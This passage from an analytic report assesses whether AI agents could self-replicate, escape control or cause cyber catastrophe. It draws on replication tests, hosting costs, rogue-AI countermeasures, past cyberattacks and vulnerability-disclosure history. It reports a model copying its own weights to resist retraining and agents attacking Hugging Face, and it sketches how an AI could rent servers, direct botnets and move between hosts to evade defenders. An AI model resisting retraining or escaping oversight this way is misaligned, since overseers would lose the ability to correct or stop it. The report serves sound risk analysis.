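Motive is another barrier, since every agent in this experiment was following instructions. Air and colleagues cite research in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own parameters out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. A model can evidently act this way under particular conditions, but nobody has shown that current models are generally inclined to.

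### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the parts of self-replication separately. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

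Those two models and the others near the top did better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy on new computers and keeping access to them. The last two skills matter more for whether an AI could survive discovery. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without being detected. It also found no sign that any model had tried to replicate without being told to.

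Another test from that period, *SOCK* (2025), found significant obstacles to persistent replication, including that models had trouble keeping track of information over a long task. Air and colleagues had the same problem in 2026. In many of their failed copies, an agent ran out of room for the text it was working with, or a transfer took too long.

These results are somewhat old. The newest model in the Palisade experiment came out in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is a far better hacker. It would probably break into harder targets and, judging by the trend in the Claude models, install a copy of itself more reliably. Testing its ability to replicate would be useful, particularly because the companies have reduced the role of replication tests in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects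 whether it releases a model, and Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger stronger security.

### Whether enough computers could run it

John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who called escape unrealistic, told Ortutay that fears of a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence four months earlier, though for models much weaker than the best ones. But Thickstun's main objection was that few computers can run the strongest models.

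The memory needed to run the largest Qwen model in the experiment shows how strong this objection is. The model has 122 billion parameters, which take up the 119 GB mentioned above at about one byte each. A computer has to keep nearly all of this in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The "A10B" in the name means that the model uses only about 10 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the calculation needed but not the memory.

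An ordinary computer might have 16 GB of memory. Just holding the model would take eight such computers, and they would have to exchange data constantly over connections far slower than those inside one machine. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each shrinks the model to 61 GB, still almost four times what one computer has.

The same model fits easily on data-centre hardware. The H100, a graphics processor common in data centres, has 80 GB of memory. Air and colleagues ran the model on two of them, which left 41 GB for the text it was working on. A typical data-centre server has eight such processors, or 640 GB in total, so it could run four copies. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, more than the whole server has. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for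 GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2.

Thickstun is therefore right that a strong model could not run on most of the machines a worm can reach. This seriously weakens any scenario in which the AI itself spreads across the whole internet, but it matters less if the AI needs only a few good hosts.

Smaller models are also improving. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter of the parameters of the largest Qwen model, yet it copied itself more often. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 13.5 GB and would fit on a high-end gaming graphics card. Compression usually makes a model somewhat less capable. Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman expect models to become small enough for even cheaper household devices. The best models at hacking may still be too large for such hardware, since the largest models are improving too. But a small model only has to beat the defences of ordinary targets, many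 of which have old, unfixed flaws.

An AI system could also rent its computers, as Anthony Aguirre suggested. Air and colleagues put the cost of hardware for one copy of Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. One copy could plausibly cover that through online work or theft. A thousand copies would need roughly $1 million a month, which would be much harder to earn or steal without attracting attention.

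Rob T. Lee told Sabin that an AI swarm would have a leash, by which he meant this dependence on money and hardware. That dependence limits how many copies can run at once but doesn't necessarily prevent a few from running for a long time.

The objection is weakest against an AI that controls hijacked machines without running on them. A model on a few rented or stolen servers could direct a botnet as large as Mirai, and the cost of running the model would not rise in proportion to the number of devices. The model could handle the difficult work of adapting to defences, while ordinary malware did the routine copying.

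However, defenders could stop such a botnet by finding the servers running the model or cutting their connection to the rest, as the coalition against Conficker largely did. An AI system could respond by keeping several hosts in different countries and moving when it lost one. Nobody has shown that a current model can do this against defenders who are looking for it, and the survival premise depends on this ability more than any other.

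A rogue deployment inside an AI company avoids the hosting problem because the hardware is already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

### What "taking over the internet" would mean

Numa Dhamani thinks taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible, even for AI agents. But "take over" could mean several things, and Dhamani asked what it means in practice.

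An AI that literally took over the internet would control most of the machines connected to it. The history of worms gives no reason to expect this. Many machines sit behind firewalls that block unsolicited connections, and even an AI that could attack many kinds of system would have to spread far more widely than any worm since 1988.

Controlling the internet's traffic would take fewer machines, but no central operator directs it. About 200,000 separately run networks pass traffic to one another, and they belong to companies, universities and governments with their own staff and equipment. An attacker who seized several of the largest networks could cause severe disruption, but the engineers at those networks would be working to stop the attack from the start.

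A third meaning, and the one that best fits Amodei's word "persistent", is a botnet that people know about but cannot get rid of. Conficker came close to this, and the internet kept working. An AI botnet would be worse if it reinfected machines as fast as their owners cleaned them while still responding to commands. Defenders could also measure this during an outbreak by counting how many machines the botnet gained and lost each day and checking whether its machines still responded to whoever controlled them.

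If an AI did spread beyond its developer's control, the severity would depend on how hard it was to recover. Gruetzemacher (2026), a researcher at Wichita State University, separates losses of control over AI by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". People can manage an extremely costly incident by containing the AI and then neutralising it. If regaining control is impossible, only earlier investment in resilience would help. A botnet that forced companies to replace millions of devices would be extremely costly, but that alone would not make the loss of control permanent.

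### Responses of last resort

If a rogue AI spread around the world, governments might want a way to stop it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, considers three options that the United States might be able to use quickly and without other countries' help. The study assumes an extreme case, in which an AI has spread across the globe or soon will, and is about to threaten human well-being and the survival of the US government.

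The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. But the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and the large data centres most useful to a powerful AI are likely to be well shielded. The explosions might damage the power grid that people depend on more than they damage the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

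Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it might not be possible. One approach is to stop the largest network operators from directing traffic, which would require controlling nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States. A more practical approach is to shut down the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run it have their headquarters in the United States. Even then, many networks keep their own copies of the records for about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses directly.

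Cutting the internet's physical connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any of these shutdowns could slow a rogue AI without removing it from the machines it runs on. People would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, and the shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services that rely on it.

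Dhamani doubts a takeover because the networks are decentralised, so an attacker would struggle to seize them all. The same structure makes it difficult for a government to switch them off.

The last option is to release defensive AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible to use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options. They could also have more computing power than the rogue AI, because governments could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to scavenge. But nobody has built them. They would need to break into other people's computers and adapt without instructions, and people might not be able to control an AI with enough freedom to beat a rogue one.

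All three options look poor largely because the study assumes such a formidable opponent. Stopping an AI like the Qwen models in the Palisade experiment would not require any of them. Network operators could block its traffic, cloud companies could close its accounts, and somebody could cut the power to its servers. Vermeer deliberately left local measures like these out of the study, but expects them to be an important part of any real response, especially if countries and companies agree on them in advance.

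Such a response also depends on knowing whose AI it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and reports that attributing the attack emerged as a key need. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended.

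## How much harm network intrusion can do

An AI botnet that nobody could remove would not be a catastrophe by itself, because hijacking a million home modems does not shut down a power station or drain a bank's accounts. The worst network failures so far are the best evidence of how much harm an intruder could do.

### The worst events so far

The costs below are rough, and the last column leaves out deaths that researchers have only estimated statistically.

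| Event | Cause | Duration | Cost | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine power cut, December 2015 | intruders operated the switches of three electricity distributors | up to 6 hours | no good estimate | none |
| Kyiv power cut, December 2016 | malicious software built for grid equipment | about an hour | no good estimate | none |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | worm using a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier | spread for a day, disruption for about a week | about $4 billion | none |
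| NotPetya, June 2017 | tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, carrying a worm | days to weeks | about $10 billion | none |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | stolen password, then ransomware | pipeline shut for about 5 days | $4.4 million ransom, plus wider losses | none |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | ransomware at a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals | months | about £33 million | 1 |
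| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | faulty software update, with no attacker | hours to about 10 days | at least $5.4 billion | none |

WannaCry carried ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment to release them. The worm hit England's National Health Service on 12 May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) reports that it infected 34 hospital trusts and disrupted 46 more. None of the affected organisations had followed official advice to install the patch. A researcher stopped the worm from spreading that evening by activating a "kill switch" in it. Over the next week, the infected hospitals cancelled about 13,500 appointments and admitted about 6% fewer patients than usual. Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost work at £5.9 million. The British health department estimated the cost at about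 £92 million, most of it for restoring data and computers.

Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm. Another study of English hospitals, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did find higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry had affected. But the attack lasted only a few days, and hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates.

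The NotPetya worm struck six weeks after WannaCry. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The worm was apparently aimed at Ukraine, but it destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days.

The attacks on Ukraine's grid are the clearest cases of hackers causing a physical effect that the public felt. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within six hours. The 2016 attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's power supply for an even shorter time.

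Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals who hacked the company reached only its office computers, but it shut down the pipeline because it feared they would get to the controls. Panic buying then emptied petrol stations. Much of the harm therefore came from how the company and drivers reacted to the intrusion.

The CrowdStrike outage did more economic damage than most cyberattacks. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

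The strongest evidence of deaths comes from hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They found that the number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and returned to normal within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%, from roughly three per hundred patients to four. The researchers had earlier estimated that attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021 (SecureWorld, 2024). The total for all patients is probably higher.

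*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. The patients most at risk were those who need urgent treatment, such as people with strokes, and those who depend on digital equipment and can decline quickly, such as people with cancer. The review cites 170 reported incidents of patient harm from the Synnovis attack, in addition to one confirmed death. An attack can also disrupt neighbouring hospitals, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reports that a suspected ransomware attack in Guadeloupe in November 2026 forced doctors to postpone surgeries, suspend some cancer treatments and go back to pen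 and paper.

None of these events reached even the lowest of the three scales of catastrophe. That scale, "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, means at least $200 billion, or about twenty times the damage from NotPetya. Attacks have fallen much further short of mass death, since researchers have attributed only dozens of deaths to them over several years. Nothing in the record resembles a permanent loss of human control.

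The combined losses from many smaller intrusions do reach hundreds of billions. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Bitkom, a German industry association, estimated that data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage cost German companies between €211 billion and €270.8 billion in a single year. Bitkom gave a range because many companies could no longer tell whether they had been attacked. No single intrusion has cost as much as Amodei's figure, but if Bitkom's estimate is even roughly right, the figure is believable as the total cost of thousands of intrusions.

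### Why sceptics doubt a cyber catastrophe

In 2020, James Lewis, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, looked back on 25 years of warnings about cyber catastrophe. In the center's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, he wrote that the idea was "entirely imaginary" as analysis. By catastrophe he meant mass casualties and destruction, a higher standard than economic damage.

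One of his reasons is the skill required. An attacker who wants a physical effect has to find weaknesses, build tools and plan the operation, and Lewis thought that most states and all non-state groups lacked the ability. The attacker also has to understand the particular plant. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but its makers had tailored it to the equipment there. An intruder can know how to break into a company's computers without knowing which valve to open, or what else in the plant would prevent an accident.

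Even an intruder who reaches the controls may do little damage. In 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the plant shut itself down. Lewis writes that water treatment plants control their chemicals in ways that make a mass release difficult, and that poisoning a large river or lake would take more chemicals than most companies keep on hand.

Another reason is that people repair things. Lewis compares cyberattacks to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, which planners expected to break civilian morale and production. Instead, resistance hardened and factories started up again. Similarly, engineers restored Ukraine's power by hand, and Maersk recovered in ten days.

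Lewis's last reason is deterrence. The states that could do the most damage have no interest in a catastrophic attack on the United States, because they would expect an equally catastrophic response. They prefer espionage and pressure that falls short of war.

Two of his factual claims were too strong. He wrote that no one had ever died from a cyberattack, but the hospital research implies that some patients already had. He also wrote that no one died in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, but public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. These corrections don't bring a blackout close to mass death, but they show that the harm from losing power or computers is easy to miss when it is a slight rise in deaths.

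*A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020), from the industrial control systems trade publication Control Global, raises a more basic objection. It points out that Russia and China had already placed malicious software in the American grid, and argues that peacetime experience is a poor guide to what they would do with it in a war. This is a fair criticism of Lewis's argument from history. If deterrence has prevented the worst attacks, their absence is weak evidence of how bad they would be.

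The political scientists Thomas Rid and Erik Gartzke had made a related case about war. Tom Johansmeyer's *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, recalls Rid's conclusion that cyberwar had never happened and was unlikely to happen. Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, political and a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. Gartzke argued that damage an enemy can repair gives an attacker little lasting leverage, so a serious cyberattack makes sense only for a country also prepared to fight with conventional forces.

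Johansmeyer thinks fear of AI-driven attacks is repeating the earlier exaggerations about cyberwar. He was writing before the hacking results and break-ins of 2026, and evidence from these has since replaced some of the speculation he complained about. Rid and Gartzke explain why governments gain little from destructive hacking, but their arguments have limited force for a rogue AI, which could do damage while pursuing a goal other than winning a war.

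### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, offers an explanation that depends less on what the attacker wants. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) argues that attackers can increase the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects or their control over those effects only by giving up some of the others. He based this on Russia's operations in Ukraine, including five major disruptive ones, as he explains in *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* (Modern War Institute).

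The trade-off arises because the attacker is using somebody else's machines. As Maschmeyer explained in Lawfare, an intruder has to stay hidden at least until the damage is done, because a victim who discovers the intrusion can revoke passwords, install patches and remove the malicious software. Learning an unfamiliar system without being noticed takes time. An intruder who hurries is more likely to make a mistake or get caught, and one who aims for a larger effect has more systems to learn and more chances to be discovered.

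The intruders who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks. They controlled the attack well, but the outage lasted only hours. NotPetya did far more damage, but its makers could not control where it spread, and it reached companies in Russia.

Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several factors in concluding that these operations are of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that they can be useful in many situations but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. His theory is about strategic usefulness, so it doesn't rule out a very destructive attack by someone who doesn't mind losing control of it. NotPetya was such an attack, and it is the most costly in the table.

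### Which limits AI loosens

Of the limits on attackers, AI most clearly loosens the need for skilled labour. Lewis noted that for more than a decade people had wrongly predicted that non-state groups would soon be able to carry out the most advanced attacks. But GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-defended test network cheaply and without human help. A criminal group would still need access to such a model, and real AI-assisted attacks have so far been much simpler. Still, the shortage of experts looks like a much weaker protection than it did in 2020.

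AI does less to reduce the need for knowledge of particular plants. A model can read manuals and engineering standards quickly, and Mythos Preview sometimes completed a simulated attack that included industrial control equipment. But much of what matters about a real plant may not be written down, such as a valve that sticks or a safety device added twenty years ago. An agent would have to learn such details by watching the plant's systems, which takes time and risks detection.

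AI might also ease the trade-off that Maschmeyer describes, because operations are slow partly for organisational reasons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command's operations take weeks or months because the command inherited a patient intelligence culture, not because the technology requires it. AI agents have no such culture, and those that attacked Hugging Face moved through its clusters in hours. They were also conspicuous, as Maschmeyer would predict for such a fast operation.

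Running many operations at once matters more than speeding up each one. A team that needs six months to prepare an attack can carry out two a year. A thousand agents working at the same speed could prepare a thousand attacks in those six months and launch them on the same day. But each operation would still have to stay hidden for those six months, and if defenders discovered even 1% of them early, ten victims could warn the others.

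Simultaneous attacks would also weaken the argument that recovery limits the harm. Ukraine's engineers had to deal with only three companies, and during WannaCry most English hospitals could still take patients from the infected ones. Ghafur and colleagues warn that nobody understands what would happen if an attack hit many more hospitals at once. There are enough repair crews, spare computers and outside specialists to help a few victims at a time. If thousands of organisations needed them in the same week, an outage that normally lasts days could last much longer.

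Attacking a few widely used suppliers could have a similar reach with fewer intrusions. The CrowdStrike outage makes Rahul Madduluri's warning to Sabin about such attacks credible. The outage came from a mistake that CrowdStrike corrected within hours. An attacker could try to destroy data or interfere with the repair, as NotPetya did, and the losses might be several times larger. A $200 billion loss would still be about 37 times the $5.4 billion lost in the outage, although that figure covers only large American companies.

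AI does much less to change physical limits. A mechanical relief valve opens whether or not an intruder controls the computers, and engineers can still drive to a substation. Slow repairs help the attacker, because a large power transformer can take a year or more to replace, far longer than it takes to restore a wiped computer. But destroying such equipment remotely is harder than switching it off.

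Defenders could use AI to restore software faster, which might offset some of the attackers' gains. In the Bank for International Settlements paper *A Mythos moment?*, Pérez-Cruz concludes that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. A director at CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, told Insurance Times that the cost of an interruption may come to depend more on the ability to recover than on prevention. That seems right if attacks increasingly do their damage before anyone detects them.

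Deterrence is the limit that would constrain a rogue AI least. A government can threaten to retaliate against another government, but a nuclear threat makes no sense against an AI system running on rented servers in several countries. So Lewis's argument that capable attackers have reasons to hold back doesn't apply to a rogue AI. Such an AI would still need a reason to do mass harm, however, and July's agents had none.

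### Insurers' estimates of an extreme loss

Insurers have to think about events with no precedent, because one disaster that hits many customers at once could bankrupt them. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modeled an attack on a major payment system. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a probability-weighted average of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion for the mildest to $16 trillion for the most extreme.

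Even the mildest version of the payments attack has an estimated loss about eleven times as large as $200 billion. But the model measures lost global economic output over five years, while the NotPetya and CrowdStrike figures are mainly companies' direct losses. It is fairer to compare the attack with Lloyd's other scenarios, such as a hypothetical pandemic, which Lloyd's (2024) estimated would cost $13.6 trillion, almost four times its estimate for the payments attack.

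Lloyd's probabilities should be treated with caution. It gave the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, but also called it a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean about 3.3% every year and about 16% over five years. It gave the most extreme version a 0.12% chance over five years, but also called it a 1-in-1,000-year event, which would mean about 0.5% over the same period. According to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, the British government had also judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. No such attack has ever happened, so these probabilities rest on judgement rather than a count of past events.

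The most important assumption is that the disruption spreads through the economy faster than people can find other ways to pay. Concentration in cloud computing and payment processing makes this more plausible. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, and the London School of Economics found that three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024 and that three companies process 97% of credit card transactions, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. These figures indicate how far a failure could reach but not how long it would last, and the total loss depends heavily on both.

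Swiss Re considers the most extreme cyber losses too large for private companies to carry, and wants governments and capital markets to share them. Swiss Re would benefit from that arrangement, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though its assessment may still be right. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports that cyber insurance rates have fallen for four years in a row. This is only weak evidence against a catastrophe, because insurers cap payouts and exclude some of the worst events, so their prices mostly reflect ordinary losses.

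### Intrusion as a means to something else

Most of the recorded damage from network intrusions is direct, such as a hospital losing its computers. An intruder can also use access to get something else, in which case the size of the outage is a poor guide to the eventual harm.

Money is the most common example. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Nobody lost power or medical care, but United Nations investigators believe such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes, so the worst harm could come years later, from those weapons. An AI system could also use stolen money to rent servers, as Anthony Aguirre suggested.

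An intruder might steal weapons designs, or use private messages to blackmail an official. In Ajeya Cotra's scenario, rogue agents inside an AI company use their access to influence how it builds later models. That intrusion might do no visible damage for months.

The sceptics' arguments apply less well to theft and espionage. Backups can restore wiped files, but they can't return stolen money or make a stolen design secret again. Maschmeyer's trade-off is also less of an obstacle, because it mostly prevents attacks from being fast, destructive and well controlled all at once. A thief or spy can work slowly and has good reason to avoid conspicuous damage.

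When intrusion is a means to some further harm, the attacker still has most of the work to do after breaking in. Stolen money has to pass through people and companies that may freeze it, a stolen design has to be built into a weapon, and a blackmailed official may go to the police. This work happens largely outside computer networks, so an agent's hacking ability helps less with it.

### What extinction would require

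The gravest outcome that people attribute to AI is human extinction, and in 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer examined what it would take for AI to cause it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by looking for ways an AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

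Even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Disease is a more plausible route to extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Making the planet uninhabitable would require secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

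Vermeer's team concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to get people's help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going once there were no people to maintain its power supply and equipment.

Hacking could help an AI meet the second requirement and perhaps achieve the concealment in the third. But it wouldn't give the AI the aim, or build robots to run power stations after people are gone. The agents of 2026 came nowhere near meeting any of the four requirements. Access to Hugging Face's servers is very far from control of nuclear forces or chemical factories.

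Extinction is a far higher standard than mass death. Vermeer calls the nuclear scenario cataclysmic even though it leaves survivors, so his team's doubts about extinction are no reason to worry less about events that kill millions. The risk of those events depends on whether an intruder could reach weapons or keep essential services down long enough for people to run out of food, water or medical care. No recorded intrusion has come close to doing either.

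The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, thinks Vermeer's team examined the wrong scenarios. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the group argues that an AI with lasting control over people could order some of them to kill the rest. Survivors in remote places would then be much less of an obstacle, since the AI could take as long as it liked to find them. But the argument assumes that humanity has already lost control permanently, which is itself the most severe of the three scales of catastrophe, and the group doesn't explain how an AI could gain that control by breaking into computers.

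## Why security researchers publish the flaws they find

Someone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell. Full disclosure means publishing the details immediately. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The finder can also tell nobody, as criminals and intelligence agencies often do. Most security researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, and they expect the details to come out eventually even if the maker objects. An AI agent looking for a way into a network can read those details as easily as a defender can.

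### How publishing became normal

The dispute over publishing security flaws is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked locks that British makers had advertised as secure. A book published under his name two years later argued against keeping such weaknesses secret, on the grounds that thieves already knew more about locks than he could teach them.

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because an army can change a key far more easily than it can replace a whole system. Cryptographers still follow this rule when they design systems, but it doesn't settle what to do about a flaw in a system that people already use. Such a system already fails to meet the rule and may be safe only while nobody knows about the flaw.

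The programmers who fought the Morris worm in 1988 had no central place to share what they learned. Within weeks, DARPA funded one at Carnegie Mellon University, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). CERT took reports of flaws, passed them to software makers and usually warned the public only when a fix was ready. At first it set them no deadline for fixes, and many researchers came to believe that companies were doing nothing in the meantime.

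Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, gave those researchers somewhere to publish full details, sometimes with a working exploit. Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, says that until then companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, and sometimes threatened to sue them. When researchers announced a flaw without the details, companies called it "theoretical". He says companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published everything. Schneier was campaigning for full disclosure, but later research on how quickly companies patch supports part of his account.

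In 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each publicly known flaw its own number. Before that, two security products might use different names for the same flaw, and a customer could not easily tell whether a patch covered it.

Publishing still had powerful opponents. In October 2001, a few months after the Code Red worm, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called the practice "information anarchy". Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, replied that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict information about flaws. Some researchers and software companies settled on a compromise called responsible disclosure, in which the finder gives the maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead, which avoids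 implying that researchers who publish sooner are irresponsible.

Vendors given unlimited time could again leave flaws unfixed, so finders set deadlines for publication. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a team that Google created in 2014 to look for flaws in any company's software, allows 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021, when a vendor releases a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero has usually waited another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install it.

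Many companies also pay for reports, through programs called bug bounties. The browser maker Netscape started an early one in 1995. Bounties give researchers a legal way to profit from a flaw, but criminals and other malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the product's maker, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017).

Governments also buy flaws, because their spies and police use them to get into other people's computers. In the United States, agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret and use it. The decision depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. A secret flaw can also leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency, and one of the flaws those tools exploited made WannaCry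 possible.

### The case for publishing

Security researchers publish flaws partly because they doubt that secrecy keeps attackers ignorant. If attackers already know about a flaw, keeping it secret withholds it only from defenders. In August 2008 a court stopped three students from presenting flaws in Boston's subway ticket system at DEF CON. Schneier (2008) argued in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* that such an order wrongly assumes that attackers do no research of their own, that nobody else will find the same flaw, and that the information won't leak.

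Secrecy also weakens a company's reason to act. The maker pays to fix a flaw, but most of the harm falls on the software's users, which economists call an externality. Schneier wrote in 2007 that companies treat flaws as a public relations problem, so customers who want patches have to make that problem worse. He accepted coordinated disclosure as normal practice but thought it worked only because the researcher might publish anyway. If he is right, companies respond to researchers who wait for a patch partly because other researchers don't wait.

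Users also need the information to make their own decisions. Even without a patch, someone who knows about a flaw may be able to switch off the affected feature, watch for intruders or buy a different product.

The last part of the argument is that publishing flaws improves future products, because customers who learn where products fail can demand better ones and engineers can avoid repeating one another's mistakes. Schneier cited a Dutch case in which NXP, a chip manufacturer, tried to stop researchers from publishing flaws in a chip used in transport passes. The court ruled that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article about it. The ruling is reasonable about who was to blame, but it doesn't show that passengers and transport companies were better off after publication.

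These arguments are more convincing for some flaws than for others. A bank's security team can use a detailed warning within hours, but the owner of a home router will probably never see it. Attackers may already know about some flaws and not others, and a researcher usually can't tell which ones they know.

### The critics

Rich Mogull (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, argued that full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw without first telling the maker, helps attackers more than defenders. Most users lack the time or skill to protect themselves, so they have to wait for the maker's fix while attackers learn how to break in. This is a good objection to full disclosure but a much weaker one to coordinated disclosure, which is meant to give the maker time to prepare a fix before the flaw is published.

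Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, called disclosure a marketing ploy that had created a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to a message on Bugtraq titled *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007). Researchers and security companies do gain publicity from dramatic flaws, but a self-serving report can still lead to a fix. The market is a more serious worry, though disclosure can't be its only cause, since spies and criminals would want to buy flaws even if nobody published any.

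Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, raised the deepest objection in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He compared two ways a flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it, and the software's maker announces it together with a fix. Attackers then learn about the flaw and go after everyone who hasn't installed the fix. In the second, attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret until somebody notices, after which the same announcement, fix and attacks follow. The first is better because attackers have no period of secret use.

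But if the researcher says nothing, nobody else might ever find the flaw, and it would do no harm. Publishing is certain to cause some intrusions, and the ones it is meant to prevent might never have happened.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how quickly people are using up the supply of flaws. If a program has only a few flaws left, attackers are likely to find the same one the researcher found. If the supply is practically endless, they will probably find a different one, and fixing the researcher's flaw hardly slows them down.

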